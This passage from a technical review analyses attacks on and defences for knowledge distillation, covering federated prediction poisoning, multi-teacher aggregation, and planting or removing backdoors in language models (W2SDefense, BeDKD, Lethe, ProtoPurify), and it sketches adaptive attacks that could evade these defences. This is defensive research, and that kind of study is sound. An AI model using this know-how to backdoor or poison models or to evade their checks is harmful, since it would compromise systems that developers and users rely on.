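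where $D$ measures the distance between features, $d$ the visible difference between images, and $P$ is the limit on that difference. Suppose a company builds a face recogniser from a public teacher and retrains only the last layer. An attacker alters a photograph of Alice until its features in the teacher nearly match those of a photograph of Bob. The student computes the same features in its frozen layers, and everything after them depends only on those features, so it identifies Alice as Bob. The attacker never needs to know what the last layer does.

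*Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the attack on two students. The first recognised 83 public figures and was a face-recognition network with only its last layer retrained. The attack made it classify a face as a chosen person 92.5% of the time and as any wrong person 99.8% of the time. The second recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign and shared only the first ten of its 16 layers with its teacher. The attack made it classify a sign as a chosen kind 43.5% of the time and as any wrong kind 95.2% of the time. Ordinary perturbations computed on the teacher fooled the student on only about 2% of images, because they targeted the teacher's own classes rather than the features the two models share.

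The proposed defence adds networks called distilled differentiators, where "distilled" means pruned. For each pair of classes, the defender removes the connections and filters that images of those two classes rarely activate, then retrains what remains to tell the two apart. This takes 3,403 networks for 83 people, but they share most of their weights and need only about 3% more storage in total. When the student identifies a face as Bob, the system picks five differentiators at random from those that compare Bob with someone else. If any of them identifies the face as the other person, the system rejects the image.

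The defence relies on pruning to change the features enough for the attacker's match to fail. A photograph of Alice then looks like neither Bob nor Carol to the network that compares those two. If each network guessed, all five would answer "Bob" about 3% of the time. In the tests on faces, the defence reduced the two success rates to 6.1% and 8.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points.

Those tests used an attacker who did not know about the defence. Wu and colleagues then strengthened the attacker in two stages.

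| What the attacker knows | Chosen wrong person | Any wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only, no defence in place | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Teacher only | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| The defence, except how much of each layer it prunes | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| The defence and the exact pruned networks | 26.2% | 80.1% |

They conclude that the defence remains robust when the attacker knows the strategy. That is hard to accept if any wrong answer serves the attacker, since a rate of 40.0% is nearly five times the original figure and 80.1% is close to having no defence. They treat the pruning ratios as a secret, but also report that more than half of the differentiators can share the same ratios, which makes the ratios easier to guess.

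The two adaptive figures are not fully comparable with the others. Wu and colleagues say these attacks target one pruned network, so the rates may measure success against a single differentiator rather than the five the system uses. If so, the complete defence would do better than the table suggests. But the attacker did not try to fool many differentiators at once, which would be the obvious next step against a random selection of them.

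### What an adaptive test has to include

A tester needs gradients through the whole student, including any checks around it. For the differentiators, this means optimising one perturbation against the student and a large sample of pruned networks, so that it works against whichever five the system picks. Testing with only one loss can also greatly overstate the benefit of a change to the defence. When Zhu and colleagues gave the student's own answers much more weight in IAD, clean accuracy fell by almost five points. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 52.14% to 55.78%, but under an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss on the logits it rose only from 50.74% to 51.29%.

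The teacher's gradients can also help the search for disagreements, which *AdvFunMatch* tested with and without them. With a two-step search, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.47% when the search used both models' gradients and 44.81% when it treated the teacher's answer as fixed. The teacher's answer changes with the image, so a search that ignores this finds weaker examples. An attacker who wants teacher and student to give the same wrong answer, perhaps to get past a system that compares them, would also need to account for this change.

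Tests should also include perturbations computed using only the teacher. The transfer-learning attack shows that these can be enough to fool a student that reuses the teacher's layers. In adversarially robust distillation, the student copies only the teacher's outputs, and the main evaluations of ARD and IAD use attacks computed on the student. A tester could compute perturbations on the public teacher and on a surrogate student, then try them on the real student. If these perturbations worked better than direct attacks, that would suggest gradient masking.

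Finally, the attacker should control some of the distillation inputs. The published tests of ARD and IAD use clean training sets, so they do not show whether a robust teacher would stop the poisoning attack of *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*. It may not, because the CIFAR-10 teacher with 46.70% accuracy under AutoAttack had a clean accuracy of 83.06%, so small perturbations could still change its prediction on about 44% of the test images that it normally classified correctly. Causing a particular wrong prediction, as the attack requires, is harder, but the attacker can discard every image on which the perturbation fails. With an ordinary teacher, poisoned copies of 10% of one class were enough for an ASR of about 75%. ARD's training perturbations are also too faint to hide a bright red dot, so the student would probably still learn to associate the dot with the false class.

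## Many teachers, some of them malicious

A defender with several teachers can average their answers or take a vote, so that no single teacher has to be reliable. Researchers have tested this idea in federated learning, where many participants train a model together, and in a scheme where the defender buys models from several suppliers and assumes any of them may be dishonest. In both cases, the protection depends on how many teachers are malicious and whether they make the same errors.

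### Federated distillation

Federated learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data, and a central server combines the results. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), clients send their model weights and the server averages them. In federated distillation, they send predictions instead. In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) study a simple version called FedDistill, which repeats four steps.

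1. The server sends its current model to every client.
2. Each client trains that model on its private data.
3. Each client runs its model on a public set of unlabelled images and sends back the class probabilities.
4. The server averages the probabilities for each image and trains a student on them.

The clients are the teachers, and the public images are the distillation set. The student has no true labels to correct the teachers' mistakes. With 20 honest clients, FedDistill was less accurate than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 (86.8% versus 88.6%) but more accurate on CINIC-10 (80.2% versus 75.1%). FedDistill's clients uploaded less than a tenth as much data as FedAvg's.

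### How far one client can move a label

Suppose ten clients label a photograph of a car. Nine are honest, and on average they give car a probability of 0.60, lorry 0.25 and carrot 0.15. The tenth is malicious and gives lorry a probability of 1. The average over all ten is 0.54 for car, 0.325 for lorry and 0.135 for carrot, so the student still learns mainly "car".

The malicious client can't move any of these probabilities by more than 0.1, because it supplies a tenth of the average and a probability cannot exceed 1. It can change the top class only if the honest clients are nearly undecided. If they had averaged 0.48 for car and 0.42 for lorry, the same malicious answer would have produced overall averages of 0.432 for car and 0.478 for lorry.

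Weights have no such limit. Suppose the nine honest clients all send 0.2 for one weight, and the attacker wants the average to be 5. The attacker can send 48.2, since (9 × 0.2 + 48.2) / 10 = 5. The same calculation works for every weight in the network, so a single client can replace the server's model with any other. On CINIC-10, Roux and colleagues found that FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise, while FedDistill lost only about three points when 45% of clients agreed on a random class for each image. Neither system had a defence, and a FedAvg server could at least reject absurdly large weights.

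The limit also disappears if the server averages logits. If nine clients send 6, 2 and 1 and the tenth sends 0, 1,000 and 0, the average is 5.4, 101.8 and 0.9, and the student learns "lorry" with near certainty. Converting each client's logits to probabilities before averaging prevents this. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which combines clients' answers at test time instead of distilling them, makes a similar criticism of COPUR, an earlier defence that cleans the answers as logits and is therefore very sensitive to their size.

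Distillation also does not make a federated system safer if clients still send weights. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) report in *HYDRA-FL* that distillation techniques meant to handle differences between clients' data worsen the damage from poisoned models.

For a group of malicious clients making up a share $b$ of the total, the averaged label is

$$\bar p = (1-b)\,p_H + b\,p_M$$

where $p_H$ is the honest clients' average and $p_M$ the malicious clients'. The group can make its chosen class the top one if the honest clients' lead for the true class over that class is less than $b/(1-b)$.

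| Malicious clients out of 20 | Largest change to any averaged probability | Honest lead they can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The values in the last column grow faster than the number of attackers. Two malicious clients can change only the labels of ambiguous images, while nine can change nearly all labels.

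Roux and colleagues also prove that malicious clients can change the gradient of the server's loss by at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\,b$, where $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest distance between two sets of class probabilities and $C$ depends on the network and the data. Training therefore still ends near a point that honest labels could have led to. But $C$ may be very large in a deep network, so a defender can't tell from the theorem how much accuracy the server's model will keep.

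### Attacks on the shared predictions

The attackers in these experiments see the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, and they can coordinate. They make up less than half of the clients and cannot change identity between rounds.

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for this setting. The loss maximisation attack (LMA) makes the averaged label as wrong as possible by the server's own measure, by predicting the class that honest clients consider least likely. The class prior attack (CPA) predicts the class least related to the one they consider most likely, such as carrot for a photograph of a car. It uses another trained model to determine which classes are related. The researchers concede that attackers would not realistically have such a model, and they use it to estimate the most damage CPA could do.

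With nine malicious clients out of 20, LMA cut accuracy on CINIC-10 from 80.2% to 54.6%, and CPA cut it to 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 73.4% under LMA and 68.4% under CPA. Neither attack did much damage when few clients were malicious.

That last result is weaker evidence for FedDistill than it seems, because both attacks choose unlikely classes, which have the largest lead to overcome. A small group would do better to choose a class to which the honest clients already give a fairly high probability, as in the example with 0.48 for car and 0.42 for lorry. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) similarly adjusts the confidence of the malicious predictions so that the model chooses wrong but plausible answers. It reports that this reduces accuracy more on three image datasets than the earlier attack in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated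 Distillation* (2024), which aims for highly confident errors.

### Scoring clients over several rounds

One way to resist such attacks is to replace the average with a statistic less affected by extreme values, such as the geometric median. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. Cronus, an earlier defence, discards the most suspicious predictions for each image separately.

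ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, judges each client by its record. For each public image, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, because a coordinated group should stand out along it. It measures how far each client lies from the average in that direction and adds up the distances over all images. The total is the client's outlier score $s_i$, which reduces the client's weight $w_i$ in the average:

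$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{-s_i}$$

The server carries the weights over to the next round. If an honest client scores 0.5 in every round and a malicious one scores 2, the malicious client has 22% of the honest client's weight after one round and about 1% after three.

The table gives accuracy on CINIC-10. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious in every row except the first. The last two rows add a constraint called HIPS to the attacks.

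| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Same random class | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| LMA | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| CPA | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| LMA with HIPS | 75.3% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| CPA with HIPS | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 72.9% |

ExpGuard almost cancelled the effect of the unconstrained attacks, but it is less clear that the clients' history was responsible. Roux and colleagues write that combining ExpGuard's weights with the other ways of aggregating predictions made all of them significantly more resilient, but their figures do not support this. Against CPA on CINIC-10, accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.9% with the geometric median, and from 65.9% to 66.1% with Cronus. On CIFAR-10, Cronus kept 74.5% accuracy without the history and 2.3% with it.

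Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so a student with 2.3% must have learned labels that were systematically wrong. The most likely explanation is that the server misjudged the clients early on and gave the malicious ones most of the weight. The average would then have moved towards them, and the honest clients would have looked like outliers in later rounds. One column of the CIFAR-10 results repeats the CINIC-10 figures exactly, which suggests a copying error in that table, so some caution is necessary.

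### Malicious predictions that resemble honest ones

HIPS requires every malicious prediction to be a mixture of the predictions that honest clients made for the same image. If the honest clients give "car" a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, a malicious client must also stay in that range. This constraint makes the attack much weaker against a plain average. Under CPA, accuracy with no defence was 74.2% with the constraint and 45.9% without it. But in five of the six comparisons in the table, the defences did worse against the constrained attack, because the malicious predictions no longer stood out. The exception was Cronus under CPA, where accuracy hardly changed.

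The geometric median and Cronus even did worse than the plain average. An ordinary median shows how this can happen. Suppose eleven honest clients give probabilities for "car" of 0.40, 0.45 and so on up to 0.90, with an average of 0.65. Nine malicious clients all answer 0.45. The average over all 20 is 0.56, but the median is 0.45, the value the attackers sent. An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest answers, but attackers who send similar answers can still decide where in that range it falls.

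The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the most useful comparison is each defence's lowest accuracy across the attacks. On CINIC-10, that was 45.9% for the plain average, 65.8% for the geometric median, 65.9% for Cronus and 72.9% for ExpGuard. ExpGuard was also the best on CIFAR-10, where its lowest accuracy was 83.2%. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy with ExpGuard fell from 66.8% without an attack to 49.3% under LMA with HIPS and 46.4% under CPA with HIPS. Honest clients may disagree more when there are 100 classes, which would leave attackers more room within the constraint.

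Differences between the clients' data would probably have a similar effect. In all these experiments, the clients' private images came from the same distribution. Real hospitals treat different patients, so their honest predictions would vary more, and a hospital with unusual cases might look like an attacker. Roux and colleagues chose similar data because differences between clients cause difficulties even without an attack.

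HIPS is an adaptive attack on outlier detection in general, but it does not optimise against ExpGuard. The attackers already see every honest prediction, so they could simulate the server's scoring and choose the most damaging answers that keep their weights high. They could also behave honestly until the last round, since FedDistill trains its student from scratch in every round and the final model depends most directly on the last round's labels. They would still receive a bad score for that round, but their history would not count against them.

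### Logits and smaller groups of attackers

Other attacks on federated distillation alter logits. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) argue that earlier poisoning attacks were inefficient in this setting because they targeted model weights. Their attacker studies the clients' logits, then shuffles the scores between classes. They also propose a way to detect the attack.

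*FedEMA-Distill* (2026), a more recent defence, combines logits using either the median of each class's score or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. It claims secure training with up to about 20% malicious clients, a much easier test than 45%. Either statistic would stop one client from deciding the result with a logit of 1,000, but a group could still shift the result within the honest range, as HIPS does.

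This method suits logits better than probabilities. Roux and colleagues give an example in which three clients send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each class separately gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which is not a valid set of probabilities because it adds up to 0.9.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a small group has planted a backdoor. Wang and Zhao's BackWeak, which relies on slight shifts in soft labels, still worked on most triggered images when those labels had a weight of 0.3 in the student's loss. This resembles a federation in which attackers hold 30% of the vote and everyone else sends the correct label. The comparison is rough, because honest clients send soft labels rather than the correct label and the temperatures may differ. Still, it suggests that a group too small to lower accuracy could be dangerous.

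### Combining seven backdoored models

*Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) drops the assumption that most teachers are honest. The defender has seven models from outside suppliers and a small set of clean, labelled images. The defender averages the models' logits on these images and trains an intermediate teacher on the averages and the true labels. A smaller student then learns from the intermediate teacher and the same labels.

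In the tests, all seven models had backdoors. Each had its own trigger, such as a coloured square, a chequered patch or a faint image blended over the whole picture, and all seven triggers led to the same target class. Three of the CIFAR-10 triggers were about 75% similar, to represent suppliers who happen to use nearly the same trigger. The table gives ASR averaged over the seven triggers.

| Model | ASR, MNIST | Clean accuracy, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
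|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.0% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 85.3% |
| Soft vote of the seven | 17.2% | 99.5% | 12.0% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote of the seven | 5.6% | 99.5% | 5.1% | 83.1% |
| Intermediate teacher | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| Student | 0.1% | 98.9% | 5.4% | 66.8% |

Heydari and colleagues give 0.1% and 2.6% as their headline results, but the 2.6% is the attack success rate (ASR) of the intermediate teacher. The student, which the defender would deploy, had an ASR of 5.4% on CIFAR-10. A simple majority vote had a slightly lower ASR, at 5.1%, and its clean accuracy was 16 points higher. The student's advantage is that it is smaller, with 2.8 million parameters compared with about 57 million for the seven voting models.

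Even the low ASR may have little to do with having seven teachers. Lee and colleagues found that two backdoors with similar triggers, BadNets and Blend, almost entirely disappeared during clean distillation from a single teacher. Distilling from just one of the seven teachers would have shown whether the other six helped.

Another missing control is a model trained only on the clean images, about 4,000 for CIFAR-10. In the original tests of NAD, a network trained from scratch on 2,500 such images reached 61.21% accuracy. The networks and training differed, but this is close enough to the student's 66.8% that most of the student's accuracy may have come from the true labels.

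Heydari and colleagues write that their results also hold for more adaptive backdoors, but they do not test an attacker who knows the scheme. Such an attacker would use a backdoor designed to survive clean distillation, such as BackWeak. Averaging seven models would dilute BackWeak's shifts to about a seventh of their size if only one supplier used it, but the shifts would add up if all seven used it with the same trigger and target class. A majority vote would also fail against a shared trigger, because all seven models would give the same wrong answer.

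### When teachers fail together

Using several teachers protects a student only if most of them are uncompromised or the compromised ones respond to different triggers. How likely this is depends on whether the teachers become compromised independently. Suppose each of seven models has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. If the chances are independent, four or more will contain one only about 0.3% of the time. If all seven inherit any backdoors from the same public model, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single teacher.

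Counting teachers can also be misleading in an open federation, where one attacker may register many clients. ExpGuard's use of client history offers little protection if an attacker can discard an account with a bad record and open a new one.

Honest teachers can also make the same mistake. Every client in FedDistill starts each round from the same model and labels the same public images. The poisoned images of Wu, Mitra and colleagues made a clean teacher's prediction match a false label, and such perturbations often carry over between similar networks. An attacker who added such images to the public set could mislead many honest clients at once, without controlling any of them. The clients would agree on the wrong label, so neither a median nor an outlier score would reveal the attack to the server.

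## Removing backdoors from language models by distillation

Retraining all the weights of a large language model for a new task takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains only a small number of parameters. LoRA, a common form of PEFT, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If the original model had a backdoor, the trigger often still works after such a small change.

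Two defences use distillation to remove backdoors from language models. W2SDefense relies on a small teacher that the defender trains on clean data. BeDKD uses the backdoored model itself as the teacher and relies on the defender finding some of the poisoned data.

### A small clean teacher

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed W2SDefense, a three-step method for a developer who has a suspect model and a clean, labelled dataset for the task.

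1. Download a small language model from its official source. The main experiments use BERT, which has 110 million parameters.
2. Add a layer that makes its features the same length as the large model's, then fine-tune all its weights on the clean data. This model is the teacher.
3. Train the suspect model as the student on the same data, using LoRA.

The student minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + \beta\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \gamma\,\|h_S - h_T\|_2^2$$

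where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the final-layer features of student and teacher. The first two terms make up the usual distillation loss, at temperature 2, and the third aligns the features. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 or 5 and the other two weights to 0.001 or 0.2, depending on the dataset and model.

The students were Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The trigger was a rare string of letters in BadNet, a fixed sentence in InSent and a particular sentence structure in SynAttack. The tasks were to classify film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR) as positive or negative, and to sort news articles into four topics (AG's News). The table gives averages over the three students.

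| Dataset and attack | ASR, LoRA alone | ASR, W2SDefense | Clean accuracy, LoRA alone and W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | 97.5% | 5.2% | 96.0%, 96.2% |
| SST-2, InSent | 91.1% | 10.2% | 96.1%, 95.6% |
| SST-2, SynAttack | 19.8% | 15.7% | 96.1%, 95.8% |
| CR, BadNet | 95.4% | 5.8% | 93.8%, 93.2% |
| CR, InSent | 94.0% | 11.2% | 93.1%, 91.6% |
| CR, SynAttack | 20.3% | 13.5% | 90.4%, 91.0% |
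| AG's News, BadNet | 93.4% | 7.7% | 92.8%, 91.9% |
| AG's News, InSent | 93.9% | 16.6% | 93.2%, 91.3% |
| AG's News, SynAttack | 89.2% | 33.6% | 92.4%, 92.2% |

W2SDefense removed most of the first two backdoors with little loss of accuracy. On the review datasets, SynAttack barely worked even without the defence, so those results are weak evidence of the defence's effect. On AG's News, where SynAttack did work, the ASR after W2SDefense was still 46.8% in Vicuna. The defence also worked on a summarisation task, cutting the ASR from 95.62% to 0.19%. A test on four sizes of Qwen2.5 is less reliable, because the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those for Llama 3 in the main results.

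Aligning the features lowered the ASR much more than matching the soft labels. Against InSent on SST-2, the ASR was 83–100% after training on true labels alone, 69–91% when soft labels were added, and 5–33% when feature alignment was added instead. A likely reason is that a backdoored student already classifies clean reviews correctly, so its outputs are close to the teacher's and matching them changes little. Its features need not resemble BERT's, so aligning them changes the student more, which may disrupt the backdoor. If so, how much the teacher's features differ from the student's may matter more than what the teacher has learned. Aligning the student's features with those of an untrained BERT would test this.

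Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about W2SDefense. In the closest experiment, the attacker poisoned the model using the defender's task data instead of similar data, and the attack success rate after the defence was between 3.7% and 7.2%. Using that data helps the attacker plant the backdoor but does not protect it from distillation. A proper adaptive test would use simulated purification, as in the test of GARD. BERT is public, so an attacker with similar data could train a close copy of the teacher for the simulation.

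### A small poisoned teacher

The same lead author had already used this approach for an attack. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a victim without enough computing power hands the training of a large model to someone who turns out to be the attacker. The attacker also wants to save money by using LoRA, but LoRA is as poor at planting backdoors as at removing them. On SST-2, full fine-tuning of the language model OPT on poisoned data gave the BadNet attack an ASR of 99.23%, compared with only 15.51% for LoRA.

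The attacker plants the backdoor in a small BERT by full fine-tuning, which takes little compute at that size, and uses it as the teacher. The large student then trains with LoRA on the same poisoned data. The student's loss has the same three parts as in W2SDefense, but uses the teacher's logits instead of the teacher's soft labels. In the main experiments the poisoned texts keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over four students (OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral). ProAttack uses the wording of the prompt as its trigger.

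| Attack | SST-2, LoRA alone | SST-2, poisoned teacher | CR, LoRA alone | CR, poisoned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 35.9% | 94.4% | 28.8% | 97.3% |
| InSent | 49.2% | 97.9% | 56.3% | 97.8% |
| SynAttack | 80.4% | 91.4% | 85.3% | 91.4% |
| ProAttack | 65.3% | 98.7% | 56.8% | 97.7% |

Average clean accuracy fell by up to two points on SST-2 and up to four on CR. Of three defences that filter or rewrite the input, two left the attack success rate of the InSent version above 88%, and the third reduced it to between 30% and 75%.

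Both papers support their method with the same inequality from information theory, which states that distillation increases, or at least does not reduce, the mutual information between the student's features and its output. The defence paper uses it to argue that distillation helps the student forget a backdoor, and the attack paper uses it to argue that distillation helps the student learn one. The inequality therefore cannot explain the safety of W2SDefense, which depends on the teacher being clean.

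Whether the teacher is clean depends in turn on the defender's dataset, which W2SDefense uses both to train the teacher and as the distillation set. An attacker who slipped triggered texts into this dataset would compromise both the teacher and the distillation set, and the defender would be running something close to the attack. The attacker might not need many texts, because W2SDefense trains its teacher by full fine-tuning, and when Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tuned OPT, BadNet's ASR approached 100% with just over 250 poisoned examples.

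The two papers leave open whether a poisoned teacher could pass on a backdoor through clean texts alone. In the attack, the distillation texts contain the trigger, so the teacher's logits directly expose the backdoor to the student. This may also explain why matching outputs mattered more there. With BadNet on OPT and SST-2, feature alignment alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at about 14%, matching the logits raised it to 72%, and doing both raised it to 95%. Transfer would be harder if an attacker had tampered only with the downloaded BERT and the defender's texts were clean. The natural backdoor to test in that case would be one designed to survive distillation.

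### The backdoored model as its own teacher

*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has trained a text classifier on a dataset that an attacker poisoned. The developer still has the dataset but doesn't know which texts are poisoned, and also has a small set of clean texts (320 per class in the main experiments). BeDKD first finds some of the poisoned texts, then trains the model away from its own response to them.

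1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on the clean texts with deliberately wrong labels. A distillation term keeps the copy's outputs and features close to the original's, to preserve its response to the trigger.
2. Run the original and the copy on the training set, and collect 32 texts on which they still agree. These are probably poisoned.
3. Make the original the teacher and a fresh copy of it the student. Alternate between training the student to imitate the teacher on clean texts and penalising it for imitating the teacher on the suspected poisoned ones.

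In the second step, BeDKD measures agreement by averaging the absolute difference between the probabilities the two models give each class. Suppose the original gives an ordinary review 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for positive. The copy, having learned wrong labels, gives 0.20 and 0.80, so the average difference is 0.75. On a review with the trigger, the original gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the copy gives 0.95 and 0.05, because both still respond to the trigger. The average difference is 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so BeDKD treats the review as poisoned.

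In the third step, the loss on clean texts is

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy with the text's label, $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures the distance from the teacher's outputs and features, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. On suspected poisoned texts the loss is $-L$, so the student improves by moving away from both the attacker's label and the teacher's answer. This negative loss has no lower limit, and only the training on clean texts keeps it from damaging the rest of the model.

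The balance between the two kinds of text therefore matters. Using 80 clean texts per class instead of 320 lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 90.48% to 85.09% for one attack. Using 640 clean texts per class raised the attack success rate of another from 4.86% to 10.09%.

The main tests used BERT models, which are far smaller than W2SDefense's students. The tests covered six attacks, with triggers ranging from rare words to a poetic style and paraphrases by GPT-3.5, and the table gives averages over them. OLID is a dataset of offensive and inoffensive messages.

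| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, W2SDefense | ASR, BeDKD | Clean accuracy before and after BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.95% | 66.53% | 27.25% | 1.79% | 90.0% → 90.5% |
| OLID | 97.81% | 84.41% | 17.61% | 1.27% | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| AG's News | 99.19% | 60.47% | 3.34% | 0.81% | 93.6% → 93.6% |

The conference version, *BeDKD* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also claims a 98% reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Its comparison with W2SDefense is less fair than it looks. W2SDefense was tested with one BERT teaching another, which removes its main idea of using a small teacher for a large student, and its clean data for SST-2 and OLID came from other datasets. W2SDefense also doesn't use poisoned texts, whereas BeDKD needs them. A developer who has downloaded only a finished model therefore cannot use BeDKD in this form.

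These tests also provide a useful benchmark for W2SDefense. A BERT trained on clean data scored 91.97% on SST-2 and 93.96% on AG's News. W2SDefense's large students scored about 96% and 92%, so rescuing a large model was worthwhile for film reviews but less clearly so for news. There, a developer with enough clean data might do better to deploy the small teacher and discard the suspect model. (The clean BERT had up to 120,000 news articles to learn from, and W2SDefense used 8,000.)

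BeDKD's penalty on poisoned texts is essential. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary distillation from the backdoored model on SST-2, the student's average attack success rate was still 92.91%. The student starts as a copy of its teacher, so imitation alone does little to change it. NAD had a similar problem when it matched raw activations.

### When the filter picks the wrong texts

Missing some poisoned texts does little damage to BeDKD, because it needs to find only 32. On SST-2 it missed 42% of the texts with a syntactic trigger and 50% of those in a poetic style, yet the final attack success rates were 2.48% and 4.86%. Flagging a clean text is worse, because the student then learns to move away from a correct answer. BeDKD wrongly flagged between 0.7% and 2.1% of clean texts, depending on the attack.

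Even these low rates become a problem when few training texts are poisoned. If 1,000 of 10,000 training texts have the syntactic trigger, then at the measured error rates BeDKD would flag about 579 of them and 124 clean texts, so roughly 6 of the 32 texts it collects would be clean. If only 100 were poisoned, it would flag about 58 of them and 137 clean texts, and 22 or 23 of the 32 would be clean. The published algorithm takes the first 32 texts below the threshold, and taking the 32 with the smallest differences instead might help.

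Flagging clean texts by mistake appears to reduce accuracy only modestly. When Wu and colleagues applied BeDKD to models trained on clean data, where any text it flags must be clean, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The greater danger is that the backdoor survives. If all 32 texts were clean, the third step would not act against the trigger, and the ASR could be close to the 92.91% left by ordinary distillation. BeDKD still worked on OLID with 5% of the training set poisoned, leaving an average ASR of 1.28%, but Wu and colleagues tested no lower poisoning rate.

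The preprint doesn't test BeDKD against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to mislead the filter by planting two backdoors, one much more stable than the other. The filter might then fill its 32 places with examples of the stable one, and the student would learn nothing about the second trigger. Another attacker could train the backdoor to change when the clean answers change, so that poisoned texts no longer stand out. A test of these attacks would need to report how many of the 32 texts were poisoned as well as the final ASR for each trigger. Otherwise, if an attack failed, readers couldn't tell whether the filter had picked out the poisoned texts or the penalty had worked despite the filter's mistakes.

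### Adaptive tests of methods that do not distil

Some recent purification methods for language models have been tested against informed attackers, including Lethe (Chen, Sun et al., 2025). Lethe dilutes the backdoor by merging the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model, which the defender fine-tunes with LoRA on about 10% of the training data. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

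The adaptive attacker knows that the defender will merge in a clean model. The attacker therefore trains a separate clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one before handing over the result, hoping to cancel the effect of the merge. Chen and colleagues tested this attack on a dataset of emotional messages, using a backdoor that requires several triggers at once.

| Model | ASR after Lethe, ordinary attack | ASR before Lethe, adaptive attack | ASR after Lethe, adaptive attack |
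|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.6% | 96.4% | 13.1% |
| Llama-2 | 3.1% | 100% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 1.2% | 100% | 10.6% |

An attacker who knew about the defence succeeded about four to nine times as often as one who did not, though the attack still failed on most triggered inputs. Chen and colleagues also cite a fall in attack success rate from 99.70% to 8.59% for the original Llama, but the first figure is for the ordinary attack. The adaptive attack's success rate on that model was 70.7% before the defence, so the true reduction is smaller.

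A simplified case suggests why the subtraction achieved so little. Suppose backdoor training adds 0.4 to one weight and clean training adds 0.2. Averaging the two models leaves the weight 0.3 above its starting value. If the attacker first subtracts 0.2 from the backdoored weight, the average change is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The subtraction cancels the clean model's contribution, but merging still halves the original backdoor change. A stronger attacker would optimise the ASR of the merged model directly. This should be much easier than simulating distillation, because merging is a single formula and needs no training run.

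*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoPurify, a method based on weight changes that different backdoors have in common. The defender trains pairs of models from the same starting point, one clean and one backdoored, and computes the difference between their weights. Combining many of these differences gives several prototypes, each a typical direction in which backdoors move a model's weights. For a suspect model, the defender picks the prototype that matches best, finds the layers where the match is strongest, and shrinks the parts of their weight changes that point in the prototype's direction. Chen and colleagues report that this brings the ASR below 10%, reduces ordinary performance by less than 3%, and withstands attackers who know the defence.

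ProtoPurify uses its prototypes as a reference signal, as W2SDefense uses its clean teacher. An attacker who obtained the prototypes could penalise weight changes in their directions while training the backdoor, much as the adaptive attack on RobustKD penalised feature variance. A leak would be especially damaging because the defender reuses the same prototypes on many models. Even if the prototypes stay secret, attackers may be able to estimate them by training their own pairs of models, because ProtoPurify works only if different attacks move the weights in similar directions. A convincing test would therefore compare an attacker who has the real prototypes with one who has only estimates, and report the ASR after purification for both.

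## What a compromised language-model teacher passes on

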